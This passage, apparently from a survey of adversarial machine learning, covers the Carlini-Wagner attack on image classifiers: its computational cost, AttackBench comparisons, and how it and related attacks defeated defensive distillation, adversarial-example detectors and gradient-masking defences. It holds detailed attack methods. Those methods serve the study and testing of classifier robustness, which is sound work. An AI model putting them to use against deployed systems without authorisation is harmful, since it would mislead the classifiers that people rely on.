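| Carlini and Wagner's comparison of penalties | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Carlini's L2 code | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Carlini's sample script | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
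| Baidu and MindSpore | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The total of 9,000 steps comes from a short demonstration by Carlini (2016), in *test_attack.py*, which lowers the steps per run to 1,000 and keeps the nine values of c. All these totals assume a single starting point and no early abort.

The step count for a search covers only one target. Attacking every wrong label of an MNIST digit takes nine times as many steps, and searching for the easiest or hardest of 100 sampled ImageNet labels, as Carlini and Wagner did, takes 100 times as many. Their comparison of penalties covered 21 combinations on 1,000 instances. With one target per instance and 200,000 steps per attack, that came to 4.2 billion steps, which was feasible only because the networks were small.

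Carlini and Wagner found that Adam came to 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, but they ran all 10,000 "for completeness". For the typical image, the last 9,000 steps of the inner loop therefore improved the result by only a few percent. The 8% of cases that had not converged still matter if the goal is the smallest change for each image and not just a good average. The 92% figure also describes convergence for one value of c, so it does not justify limiting the whole search to 1,000 steps.

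Carlini and Wagner gave no exact runtimes because they had written only some of the attacks to run in parallel on a GPU, and they thought an unfair comparison would be worse than none. They estimated that their attacks were 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, and 10 times slower than the iterative gradient sign method, a many-step version of the fast gradient sign method. No attack took more than a few minutes on any instance, which is fast enough for an attacker who wants to alter one picture.

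The C&W attack is far too slow for adversarial training, which makes new adversarial examples throughout training. Rony and colleagues consider it impractical for this purpose because it needs so many iterations. Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass per image, the same as an ordinary training step, so adding 9,000 attack steps per image would make training take roughly 9,000 times as much computation.

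### Large networks, memory and batches

Each step takes more computation on a larger network. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, needs roughly 4 billion multiply-add operations for one forward pass on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, needs about 62 billion. The backward pass to the pixels takes about as much computation as the forward pass if the software skips the weight gradients, which the attack does not use. If a multiply-add counts as two operations, one step takes about 16 billion operations for ResNet-50 and 250 billion for ViT-L/16.

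On a GPU that sustains 10 trillion operations per second, 9,000 steps would take about 14 seconds per image with ResNet-50 and 3.7 minutes with the transformer. 90,000 steps would take 2.4 minutes and 37 minutes. Attacking 5,000 images with 9,000 steps each would take 20 hours for ResNet-50 and almost 13 days for the transformer. These are estimates, and newer GPUs can run several times faster, but the ratio of about 15 between the two networks' times depends only on their operation counts.

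Each step of an attack on an image starts from the result of the last, so more hardware cannot shorten a single attack much, but it can run many attacks at once. Carlini and Wagner ran hundreds simultaneously, which raised throughput by a factor of 10 to 100. The released code, *nn robust attacks* (Carlini, 2016), has a batch size setting for this, and the sample script uses it to attack one digit toward all nine wrong labels together.

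Images in a batch do not affect each other's gradients, and the code keeps a separate c, bounds and best result for each. But Carlini's early-abort rule depends on the summed loss of the whole batch, so a few images that are still improving can keep the rest running, and a rise in one large loss can outweigh progress in several small ones. Baidu's port avoids this by attacking one image at a time.

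Memory limits the size of the batch. For each 224 by 224 colour image, the attack stores the original image, the change in w, Adam's two running averages and the best result. These take 0.6 megabytes each, or about 3 megabytes in total. The backward pass also needs intermediate results from layers throughout the network, which take up far more space. The whole batch shares one copy of the weights, but each added image needs its own intermediate results.

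### AttackBench

A direct comparison needs the same models, images and number of steps for every attack. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, set one up for 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. They took the implementations from six public libraries and from code by the attacks' inventors, and ran them on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 5,000 ImageNet images, untargeted in every case. (They give a total of 815 experiments, although their counts for the two datasets add up to 650.)

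Each attack was limited to 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes together, which allows about 1,000 ordinary steps. A wrapper around the model counted the passes. After the limit was reached, it returned the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack code could finish running without making further progress. The wrapper also saved the closest adversarial example from the run, so that implementations that return only their last image were not penalized.

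AttackBench ran most attacks with their default settings, but most C&W implementations default to 10,000 steps for each of several values of c. Cinà and colleagues changed these settings so that the entire search fitted into the budget of 1,000 steps. An even split over nine values of c would give each about 111 steps. AttackBench therefore tests how well the attack does with about one-ninetieth of the steps in Carlini's code, not the best it can do.

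The main score, called optimality, covers all sizes of change at once. Let ρ be the model's accuracy on unaltered images. As the permitted L2 distance ε grows, an attack fools more images and accuracy falls. A is the area under this falling curve, and A* is the same area for an imaginary best attack that uses, for each image, the smallest change that any tested attack found. Both areas run from 0 to ε₀, the distance at which the best attack has brought accuracy down to zero. The score is

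$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known changes are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Then ρ is 1, ε₀ is 0.8 and A* is the average distance, 0.5. An attack that finds changes of 0.25, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 has an area of 0.5375 and scores (0.8 − 0.5375)/(0.8 − 0.5), or 87.5%. If it fails on the third image, that image counts as 0.8 and the score drops to 70.8%. An attack that matches the smallest known change on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds scores 0.

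Cinà and colleagues used five CIFAR-10 models: an undefended WideResNet-28-10; a "certified" network, trained for provable robustness; a "calibrated" network, adversarially trained to generalise to unfamiliar attacks; an "obfuscated" network, whose defence makes gradients hard to use; and an "augmented" network, adversarially trained with additional data. The table gives the results for each library's C&W L2 attack. AdvLib is by two members of the AttackBench team, and ART is IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

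| Dataset and model | Library | Success | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | AdvLib | 100% | 96.0% | 999 | 999 | 261.5 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | Foolbox | 100% | 95.8% | 780 | 780 | 209.5 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | CleverHans | 100% | 95.5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 282.2 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | ART | 99.5% | 84.8% | 475 | 1,524 | 284.3 |
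| CIFAR-10, undefended | Torchattacks | 100% | 65.3% | 201 | 201 | 52.9 |
| CIFAR-10, certified | AdvLib | 88.1% | 58.2% | 846 | 845 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, certified | Foolbox | 99.6% | 58.3% | 784 | 784 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, certified | CleverHans | 76.3% | 44.0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10, certified | ART | 71.5% | 46.6% | 485 | 1,514 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, certified | Torchattacks | 73.1% | 60.3% | 379 | 379 | 1.4 |
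| CIFAR-10, calibrated | AdvLib | 100% | 81.3% | 999 | 999 | 38.7 |
| CIFAR-10, calibrated | Foolbox | 100% | 77.0% | 616 | 616 | 24.1 |
| CIFAR-10, calibrated | CleverHans | 100% | 95.2% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10, calibrated | ART | 99.4% | 88.6% | 478 | 1,521 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10, calibrated | Torchattacks | 100% | 44.8% | 230 | 230 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10, obfuscated | AdvLib | 94.8% | 79.0% | 921 | 920 | 42.7 |
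| CIFAR-10, obfuscated | Foolbox | 99.3% | 67.3% | 301 | 301 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, obfuscated | CleverHans | 59.8% | 61.2% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10, obfuscated | ART | 36.9% | 58.0% | 480 | 1,519 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10, obfuscated | Torchattacks | 51.4% | 69.3% | 163 | 163 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | AdvLib | 99.9% | 94.4% | 801 | 799 | 222.2 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | Foolbox | 100% | 94.4% | 771 | 771 | 215.0 |
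| CIFAR-10, augmented | CleverHans | 99.2% | 95.5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 298.8 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | ART | 61.2% | 68.8% | 476 | 1,523 | 307.3 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | Torchattacks | 72.9% | 84.4% | 553 | 553 | 152.0 |

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. On the undefended model, AdvLib, Foolbox and CleverHans come within a point of each other, but Torchattacks, which keeps one fixed c, stops after about 200 steps with much larger changes to the image. ART computes the gradients of the two competing logits separately, which takes extra backward passes. It makes about three for each forward pass, so it uses up its budget in fewer than 500 updates. CleverHans does best on the calibrated model and worst on the certified one.

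Success rates include images that the model misclassifies without any attack. The obfuscated model misclassifies 34.5% of images without an attack, so ART's success rate of 36.9% means that it fooled only about 4% of the images the model had classified correctly. The certified model misclassifies 61% of images without an attack.

The optimality scores of attacks that often fail look inflated. According to AttackBench, Torchattacks' version of APGD, a form of PGD with automatic step sizes, made one forward pass and no backward pass on the obfuscated model. It therefore cannot have searched for an adversarial example, and its success rate equals the model's ordinary error rate. By the formula it should score about 0, but its published score is 56.1%, just below the 58.0% for ART's C&W. The scores are easier to trust for attacks that succeed close to 100% of the time.

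Cinà and colleagues do not say what their reported times cover, but they are almost certainly times per batch, with 128 images in each CIFAR-10 batch. In a separate run with single images, 1,000 steps of an L∞ PGD attack took 10 seconds, compared with up to 282 seconds in the main experiment. If the times covered the whole test set, the attack would have run faster on single images than in batches, which is very unlikely. On the per-batch reading, batching raised throughput by a factor of about 4.5. Carlini and Wagner saw a factor of 10 to 100, and the gain here is plausibly smaller because a large network uses more of the GPU even on a single image.

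On this reading, AdvLib's C&W attack on the undefended CIFAR-10 model took 2 seconds per image for 1,000 steps on an NVIDIA V100 GPU. The full 90,000 steps of Carlini's code would take 3 minutes per image, or 21 days for the test set. For ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues published results for only the five best L2 attacks, which included FMN but not C&W. FMN took 362.8 seconds per batch of 32 images for 1,000 steps, or 11 seconds per image. C&W steps take about as long as FMN steps on CIFAR-10, so 9,000 C&W steps would take about 100 seconds per ImageNet image on this hardware.

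### Attacks that avoid the search over c

DDN, the attack by Rony and colleagues that sets the L2 size of the change directly, has no c to find. Its rule for the size ε is

$$\varepsilon_{k+1} = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_k & \text{if the image is adversarial} \\ (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_k & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

Foolbox sets the initial ε to 1, γ to 0.05 and the number of steps to 100.

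In the linear example, where the boundary lies at a distance of 0.6 and the gradient always points straight at it, the first ten sizes all succeed and shrink from 1 to 0.63. The next, 0.599, falls just short. From then on DDN alternates between a success slightly above the boundary and a failure slightly below it. Each success is 0.25% smaller than the last, because 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. By the 48th image the distance is down to 0.601. The C&W search on the same problem spends its first three runs, thousands of steps in all, on values of c that cannot work. (A real network bends the boundary, so DDN also needs its steps to improve the direction.)

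With default settings, DDN uses 100 steps, Carlini's sample script uses 9,000 and his L2 code uses 90,000. These figures only compare settings, so they don't show how many steps DDN saves at equal quality. AttackBench instead holds the number of steps roughly constant and compares the distances. The next table compares the C&W version with the best optimality on each model with DDN and two later attacks, FMN and ALMA. Like DDN, FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack by Maura Pintor and colleagues, adapts the limit on the norm during a single run. ALMA keeps a weighted penalty but adjusts the weight as it runs, using the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained optimisation.

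| CIFAR-10 model | Best C&W version | DDN (Foolbox) | FMN (AdvLib) | ALMA (AdvLib) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.0% (AdvLib) | 98.0% | 97.5% | 98.9% |
| Certified | 60.3% (Torchattacks) | 88.7% | 85.2% | 82.8% |
| Calibrated | 95.2% (CleverHans) | 97.9% | 93.7% | 62.5% |
| Obfuscated | 79.0% (AdvLib) | 83.2% | 81.2% | 37.6% |
| Augmented | 95.5% (CleverHans) | 96.6% | 96.4% | 98.4% |

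With about 1,000 steps each, DDN took 262.3 seconds on the undefended model and AdvLib's C&W attack took 261.5, because both spend nearly all their time running the network. DDN still scores higher than the best C&W version, by only one or two points on the undefended and augmented models but by 28 points on the certified model, where the Torchattacks version also fooled far fewer images. Averaged over the five models, DDN scores 92.9% and FMN 90.8%, against 81.8% for AdvLib's C&W attack, the best of the five libraries' versions by this measure. ALMA has the highest score on two models but a very low one on the obfuscated model, so removing the outer loop does not guarantee a better search.

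Cinà and colleagues noticed that nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, so the size of the step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Most also shrink the step as the run proceeds. Carlini's implementation of the C&W attack keeps a fixed learning rate and multiplies the penalty's gradient by c without normalising it, though Adam's scaling partly corrects for the gradient's size.

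A fixed-budget attack can also find small changes if the attacker searches over the budget. Cinà and colleagues doubled or halved ε until they had one success and one failure, then bisected between them, making ten attempts in total. APGD used this way matched DDN's average of 92.9% on CIFAR-10, but its slowest listed time was 709.2 seconds, against 278.0 for DDN. The search resembles the one over c, except that ε is a distance, so a success at ε immediately gives an upper bound on the smallest change. After a success with c, the attacker has to measure the image's distance from the original to get that bound.

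DeepFool is still the quickest way to get a rough answer. On the undefended model, Foolbox's version took about 80 steps and 21.2 seconds and always succeeded, but its optimality was 67.2%. On the augmented model, it took 15.7 seconds and its optimality was 50.0%.

Rounding also affects these comparisons, because an attack that leaves it out can look better than one that produces valid image files. AttackBench includes AdvLib's DDN in a standard version and in one labelled "NQ", presumably for "no quantisation", meaning that it does not round to brightness levels. The unrounded version scored 98.0% on both the undefended and calibrated models, while the standard version scored 93.3% and 82.4% respectively. The two versions scored almost the same on the augmented model.

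The AttackBench team includes inventors of DDN, FMN and ALMA, who knew these methods better than most users know C&W. But their attacks also had bad implementations. On the augmented model, FMN scored 96.4% in AdvLib and 48.0% in Foolbox, a wider gap than between any two versions of C&W on that model.

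## Why the attack is strong against classifiers, and where it falls short

In 2016, the C&W attack fooled classifiers with much smaller changes to the image than earlier attacks needed. It also broke defences that had stopped those attacks. On AttackBench, it scores slightly below several newer attacks. Its main weakness is that it needs useful gradients and a long enough search, so a network can resist it without being robust.

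### Success rates and distances

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3, a widely used classifier, had labelled correctly. Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 99.5% and 80%. The attack reached every target label on all three datasets, with these mean L2 distances:

| Dataset | C&W, easiest target | C&W, random target | C&W, hardest target | DeepFool, any wrong label |
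|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.91 |

For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner label the easiest target "untargeted" and the hardest "least likely".

DeepFool accepts any wrong label, so its results are best compared with C&W's results for the easiest target. The C&W changes were smaller by a factor of 1.6 on MNIST, 2.8 on ImageNet and 5 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST result falls short of the factor of 2 to 10 that Carlini and Wagner claim for their L0 and L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, C&W reached even the hardest target with a smaller change than DeepFool needed to produce any wrong label. But C&W's easiest-target figures are the best of nine targeted searches, or of 100 on ImageNet, whereas DeepFool runs only once.

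The 100% success rate is less informative than the distances, because Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful no matter how much it changed the image. Some earlier attacks often failed even by this standard. With any step size allowed, the fast gradient sign method reached a randomly chosen target class for 42% of MNIST images and only 2% of ImageNet images.

If the attack's average change for a randomly chosen target class were spread evenly over all pixel values, each value would shift by 16 brightness levels on MNIST, 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner could not tell the altered CIFAR-10 images from the originals, and they saw a difference in only a few of the MNIST digits, such as a 7 that the attack made the classifier label as a 6.

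The mean distance of 0.17 on CIFAR-10 may understate the change needed for correctly classified images. The network misclassifies about a fifth of the images without any attack, and for those the easiest target requires no change. If they count as zero in the mean, the mean for the other images is about 0.21. On MNIST, the distance of 1.76 for a random target is about half the 3.47 from the comparison of penalties. Carlini and Wagner do not explain the difference, but the random restarts added in the final attack may account for part of it.

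Carlini and Wagner also started the attack from completely black and completely white images, targeting each digit in turn. An earlier attack that changed as few pixels as possible had produced recognizable digits for some targets, but none of the C&W results looked like the digit the network reported. The attack can evidently make a network report a class without adding anything a person would associate with that class.

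### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was one of the most promising defences of the time. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had reported that it cut an existing attack's success rate from 95% to 0.5%. It uses a version of softmax with a temperature T:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, often 100, and uses it to label the training images with probabilities. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1". The defender then trains a second network of the same size on these soft labels at the same temperature, but runs it at a temperature of 1. The soft labels were meant to reduce overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie.

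While a distilled network is being trained, softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. They stay that large when the network runs at a temperature of 1. Carlini and Wagner measured an average total logit size (the sum of the absolute values) of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one.

Suppose distillation turns the cat picture's logits of 5, 3 and 0 into 500, 300 and 0. The probability of "dog" is then about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. A 32-bit number cannot represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores 0. The slope of each probability with respect to each logit is

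$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial Z_j} = F_i\,(\delta_{ij} - F_j)$$

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. With probabilities of exactly 1, 0 and 0, every slope is 0. An attack that works backward from the probabilities gets a gradient of zero and cannot move. L-BFGS and DeepFool both failed for this reason. In exact arithmetic, the cross-entropy of the target label would keep its slope, but if the software rounds the probability to 0 before taking the logarithm, the information is gone.

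The C&W penalty bypasses softmax. For the distilled cat picture, the penalty is 500 − 300 = 200, and its gradient is about 100 times larger than before distillation. The search over c compensates for the new scale. In the linear model with a lead of 6 and a gradient norm of 10, the smallest sufficient c was 0.12. Multiplying both the lead and the gradient by 100 lowers this c to 2 × 600/1,000² = 0.0012, while the boundary stays at a distance of 0.6. L-BFGS also worked again once Carlini and Wagner used it with a penalty on the logits.

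Working with logits is not enough by itself, however. One version of the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount, uses logits and also failed on distilled networks. It weighs changes in all logits equally, so it may skip a pixel that raises the target's logit because it also raises the logit of a class with no chance of winning. Distillation magnifies this problem. The C&W penalty, by contrast, compares the target's logit only with the largest of the others. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature T, and they could not explain why.

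The C&W L2 attack also succeeded on every image against distilled networks. The mean L2 distances on MNIST were 1.7 for the easiest target, 2.2 for a random one and 2.9 for the hardest, 12% to 25% more than on the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 they were 0.36, 0.60 and 0.92, about twice those on the ordinary network. The changes to the CIFAR-10 images were still small, but Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that distillation adds almost no value understates its effect there.

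The temperature itself made no difference. Papernot's group had seen the success rate on MNIST drop from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and saw the same trend with JSMA. With their L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and mean distance was −0.05. A higher temperature therefore made adversarial examples harder for the older attack to find without moving them further away. (They also broke distillation a second way, by transferring adversarial examples from an ordinary network.)

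### Ten detection methods

Because adversarial examples were so hard to classify correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers using their targeted L2 attack. They distinguished three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know about the detector and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has to train a substitute.

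The table gives the main results for the first two. On the unprotected MNIST network, the mean distance was 2.05. A false alarm is an ordinary image that the detector rejects.

| Detection method | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 98.5% detected on MNIST | Always succeeds on MNIST, distance 2.26 |
| Separate network that inspects the image | 98% detected on MNIST | Always succeeds on MNIST, distance 2.31 |
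| Separate network that inspects inner layers | 81% detected on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeds on CIFAR-10, distance up from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds by leaving the later components unchanged |
| Classifier limited to the main components | No separate result | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
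| Principal components of inner layers | 62% detected on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | No separate attack needed |
| Statistical test on whole sets of images | Fails on both datasets | No separate attack needed |
| Density of the last hidden layer's outputs | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST, distance 3.81 |
| Disagreement under random dropout | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, distance 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
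| Blurring the image first | Undoes 80% of the attacks on MNIST | Succeeds with no extra distance |

Some of these methods had looked much better when tested against weak attacks. The inner-layer detector, for example, caught 99% of adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, compared with 81% of those from the C&W attack.

The principal-component method depended on a quirk of MNIST. Principal component analysis describes an image as a weighted combination of patterns, ordered from most to least variable across the training set. In adversarial digits, the last patterns had unusual weights. Those patterns mainly cover the border pixels, which are almost always black in real digits, and the attack had lightened them slightly. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, so the difference disappeared.

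To evade a separate detector network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a function G with one additional class. If Z_D is the detector's output, positive for a suspected attack, the score of the additional class is

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z(x)_j$$

If the top logit is 5, a detector output of 0.2 gives the "adversarial" class a score of 6, so that class wins. An output of −0.2 gives it a score of 4, and the ordinary label wins. The C&W attack can then treat G's outputs as ordinary logits and target the wrong label, which it can reach only by fooling both networks. Carlini and Wagner made G nearly linear so that a single value of c would work throughout the search.

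The same approach failed at first against dropout. Dropout switches off random units in the network, and the detector rejects an image if the predictions disagree across, say, 30 random runs. The detector caught 60% of the adversarial examples, because it measures disagreement in probabilities and again no single c worked well. Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random versions of the network and minimised the combined logit penalty over all of them. This succeeded 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 the change had to be five times as large as on the unprotected network. They considered dropout the only method of the ten they had not completely broken, even though the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked normal.

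The attack also worked for an attacker with limited knowledge. To test this against the extra-class method, Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute network on half of the MNIST training data and the defender's network on the other half. They then made adversarial examples for the substitute, and 98% of these fooled the defender's network. The mean distance was 5.3, compared with 5.1 in the same experiment with no defence.

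### Too few iterations

An adversarial example proves that a network is vulnerable at that distance. A failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists there. Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, used Carlini and Wagner's code to measure how much the number of iterations matters. They ran untargeted attacks on MNIST classifiers and counted an attack as successful if the L2 distance was at most 3. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

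| Maximum iterations | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Nonexpansive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 51.5% | 20.3% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 16.0% | 20.1% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 7.6% | 20.1% |

With 100 iterations, even the ordinary network seems fairly robust. The adversarially trained network, from Mądry's group, looks best at 100 and 1,000 iterations but falls behind the nonexpansive network at 10,000, and its accuracy is still dropping at a million. For one image of a 0, the search found a change of size 4.4 after 1,000 iterations and 2.1 after 10,000. Carlini and Wagner found that most searches nearly converge within 1,000 iterations, but that does not hold for this network.

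Mądry's group had trained the network to resist L∞ changes, so the test goes beyond what they designed it for. On CIFAR-10, where Qian and Wegman set the limit at 1.5, more iterations had a much weaker effect. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 13.9% at 100 iterations to 9.0% at 10,000, while the nonexpansive network's accuracy stayed at about 10%.

Qian and Wegman's nonexpansive networks guarantee a minimum distance below which no change to the image can alter the label. A change of L2 size 1 can shift each logit by at most 1 and so close the gap between two logits by at most 2. The guaranteed distance is therefore half the gap between the top two logits. That gap averaged 2.8 on MNIST, which guarantees a distance of only 1.4 on average. The 20.1% accuracy at a distance of 3 therefore also rests mostly on attacks rather than on the guarantee, though its stability makes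 it more credible.

### Masked gradients

More iterations do not help if the gradient gives no useful direction. Researchers call this gradient masking, and the rounding in distilled networks is one example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's inventors had set.

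Some defences contain a step with no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, and 0.67 gives the same row, so a small change to the pixel has no effect. Athalye and colleagues used the encoding on the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth ramp on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is approximate but good enough over many steps. An adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding had kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its inventors' tests. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% of Mądry's network, which had no encoding.

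Other defences use randomness. One resized each ImageNet photograph to a random size and padded it at random before classifying it. The gradient for one random choice is of little use against the next, and the defence's designers thought it computationally impossible to attack a large range of choices at once. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples at each step, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. Randomness is a particular problem for a C&W attack with κ = 0, because the attack leaves the image only just across the decision boundary.

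For defences that claimed robustness in L2, Athalye and colleagues kept the C&W formulation and replaced only the gradient. One such defence transformed images with JPEG compression, random pixel removal and similar methods, and its strongest versions had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet. The modified attack reached every target label and reduced accuracy to 0%. The earlier failure was evidently due to the gradient, not the C&W objective.

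Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the distance succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger permitted distance does not raise the success rate.

They warned that these signs may not cover every case, but researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. A defence can pass all five checks even when its apparent robustness comes from masked gradients.

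### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

An adaptive attack, such as the dropout attack of 2017, is one that the attacker designs after seeing the complete defence. By 2020, researchers who proposed new defences commonly tested them with adaptive attacks, but often did so badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose inventors had tried to attack them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

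Croce and Hein (2020) instead automated a minimum standard in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of APGD, which is PGD with automatic step sizes. The third, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that needs no gradients. AutoAttack includes neither the C&W attack nor its search over c.

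One of the APGD versions uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that builds on the logit gap. In its untargeted form, with y as the correct label and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ as the largest and third-largest logits, this loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{Z(x)_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x)_i}{Z(x)_{(1)} - Z(x)_{(3)}}$$

For the cat picture, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = −0.4. After distillation, it is −(500 − 300)/(500 − 0), which is still −0.4. Distillation raises the C&W penalty from 2 to 200, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the penalty's gradient.

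Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the defence's inventors had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. In the remaining case, it was 0.03 points higher than reported, and the inventors had used 180 restarts in their own evaluation.

One attack is not enough to test a model, as the individual results show. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy but 0% against APGD with a loss based on logits. Another kept 79.28% against FAB, the same as with no attack, but only 20.44% against Square Attack. A minimum-norm attack that relies on gradients, such as FAB, can therefore fail completely on a model that a random search, such as Square Attack, breaks easily.

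Public leaderboards adopted AutoAttack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench ranked more than 120 models and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known figure. The ensemble does not replace adaptive attacks, and Croce and Hein themselves call it only a minimal test. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still treats adaptive evaluation as the test that matters. It counts adversarial training among the few defences that hold up, but notes that the training scales poorly to large models and does not carry over from one type of change to another. Certified defences prove that no change below some size can alter the label, but that size is usually too small for a person to notice.

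The C&W attack remains useful for estimating the smallest L2 change to an image that will fool an undefended network. On such networks, its best implementations come within a few points of the top AttackBench scores. It is also a convenient base for adaptive attacks, because an attacker can add a penalty for each further condition the image must meet. For example, Carlini and Wagner evaded the density detector by adding a second term that penalised low density.

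Other attacks, such as PGD, also use the C&W logit gap as a loss. Croce and Hein ran PGD with three losses on 43 models trained to resist L∞ changes. With the best fixed step size, average accuracy fell to 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the C&W loss and 50.47% with their own loss. On individual models, the C&W loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than theirs did, and never more than 5 points lower. On models trained to resist L2 changes, the choice of loss made little difference.

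## What the confidence parameter does

The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target class's score must exceed every other class's score before the attack stops increasing the gap. A larger κ moves the image further past the decision boundary, so it transfers better to other networks, but the change to the image is larger. How much transfer improves depends heavily on how similar the other network is to the one used to create the image.

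### A lead in logits

Despite its name, κ is not a probability. It is a difference between two logits, and softmax turns that difference into a ratio: a lead of κ makes the target e^κ times as probable as the runner-up. A lead of 5 makes it about 148 times as probable. The target's probability also depends on the other classes. With two classes, a lead of 5 means 99.3%. If all the other classes tie for second place, it means 94% with ten classes and only 13% with a thousand. (An object detector's score threshold, by contrast, is usually a limit on a probability.)

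In the linear example, the original class leads by m = 6 and the gradient g of the logit difference has norm 10. With κ above zero, the penalty becomes max(6 − 10d, −κ), which keeps falling after the image crosses the boundary. The final distance and the smallest sufficient c are

$$d = \frac{m + \kappa}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad c \;\geq\; \frac{2(m+\kappa)}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

Raising κ to 20 increases the distance from 0.6 to 2.6 and the smallest c from 0.12 to 0.52, both by a factor of 4.3. Because the smallest c grows with κ, a search that stops at c = 100 will fail on more images as κ rises.

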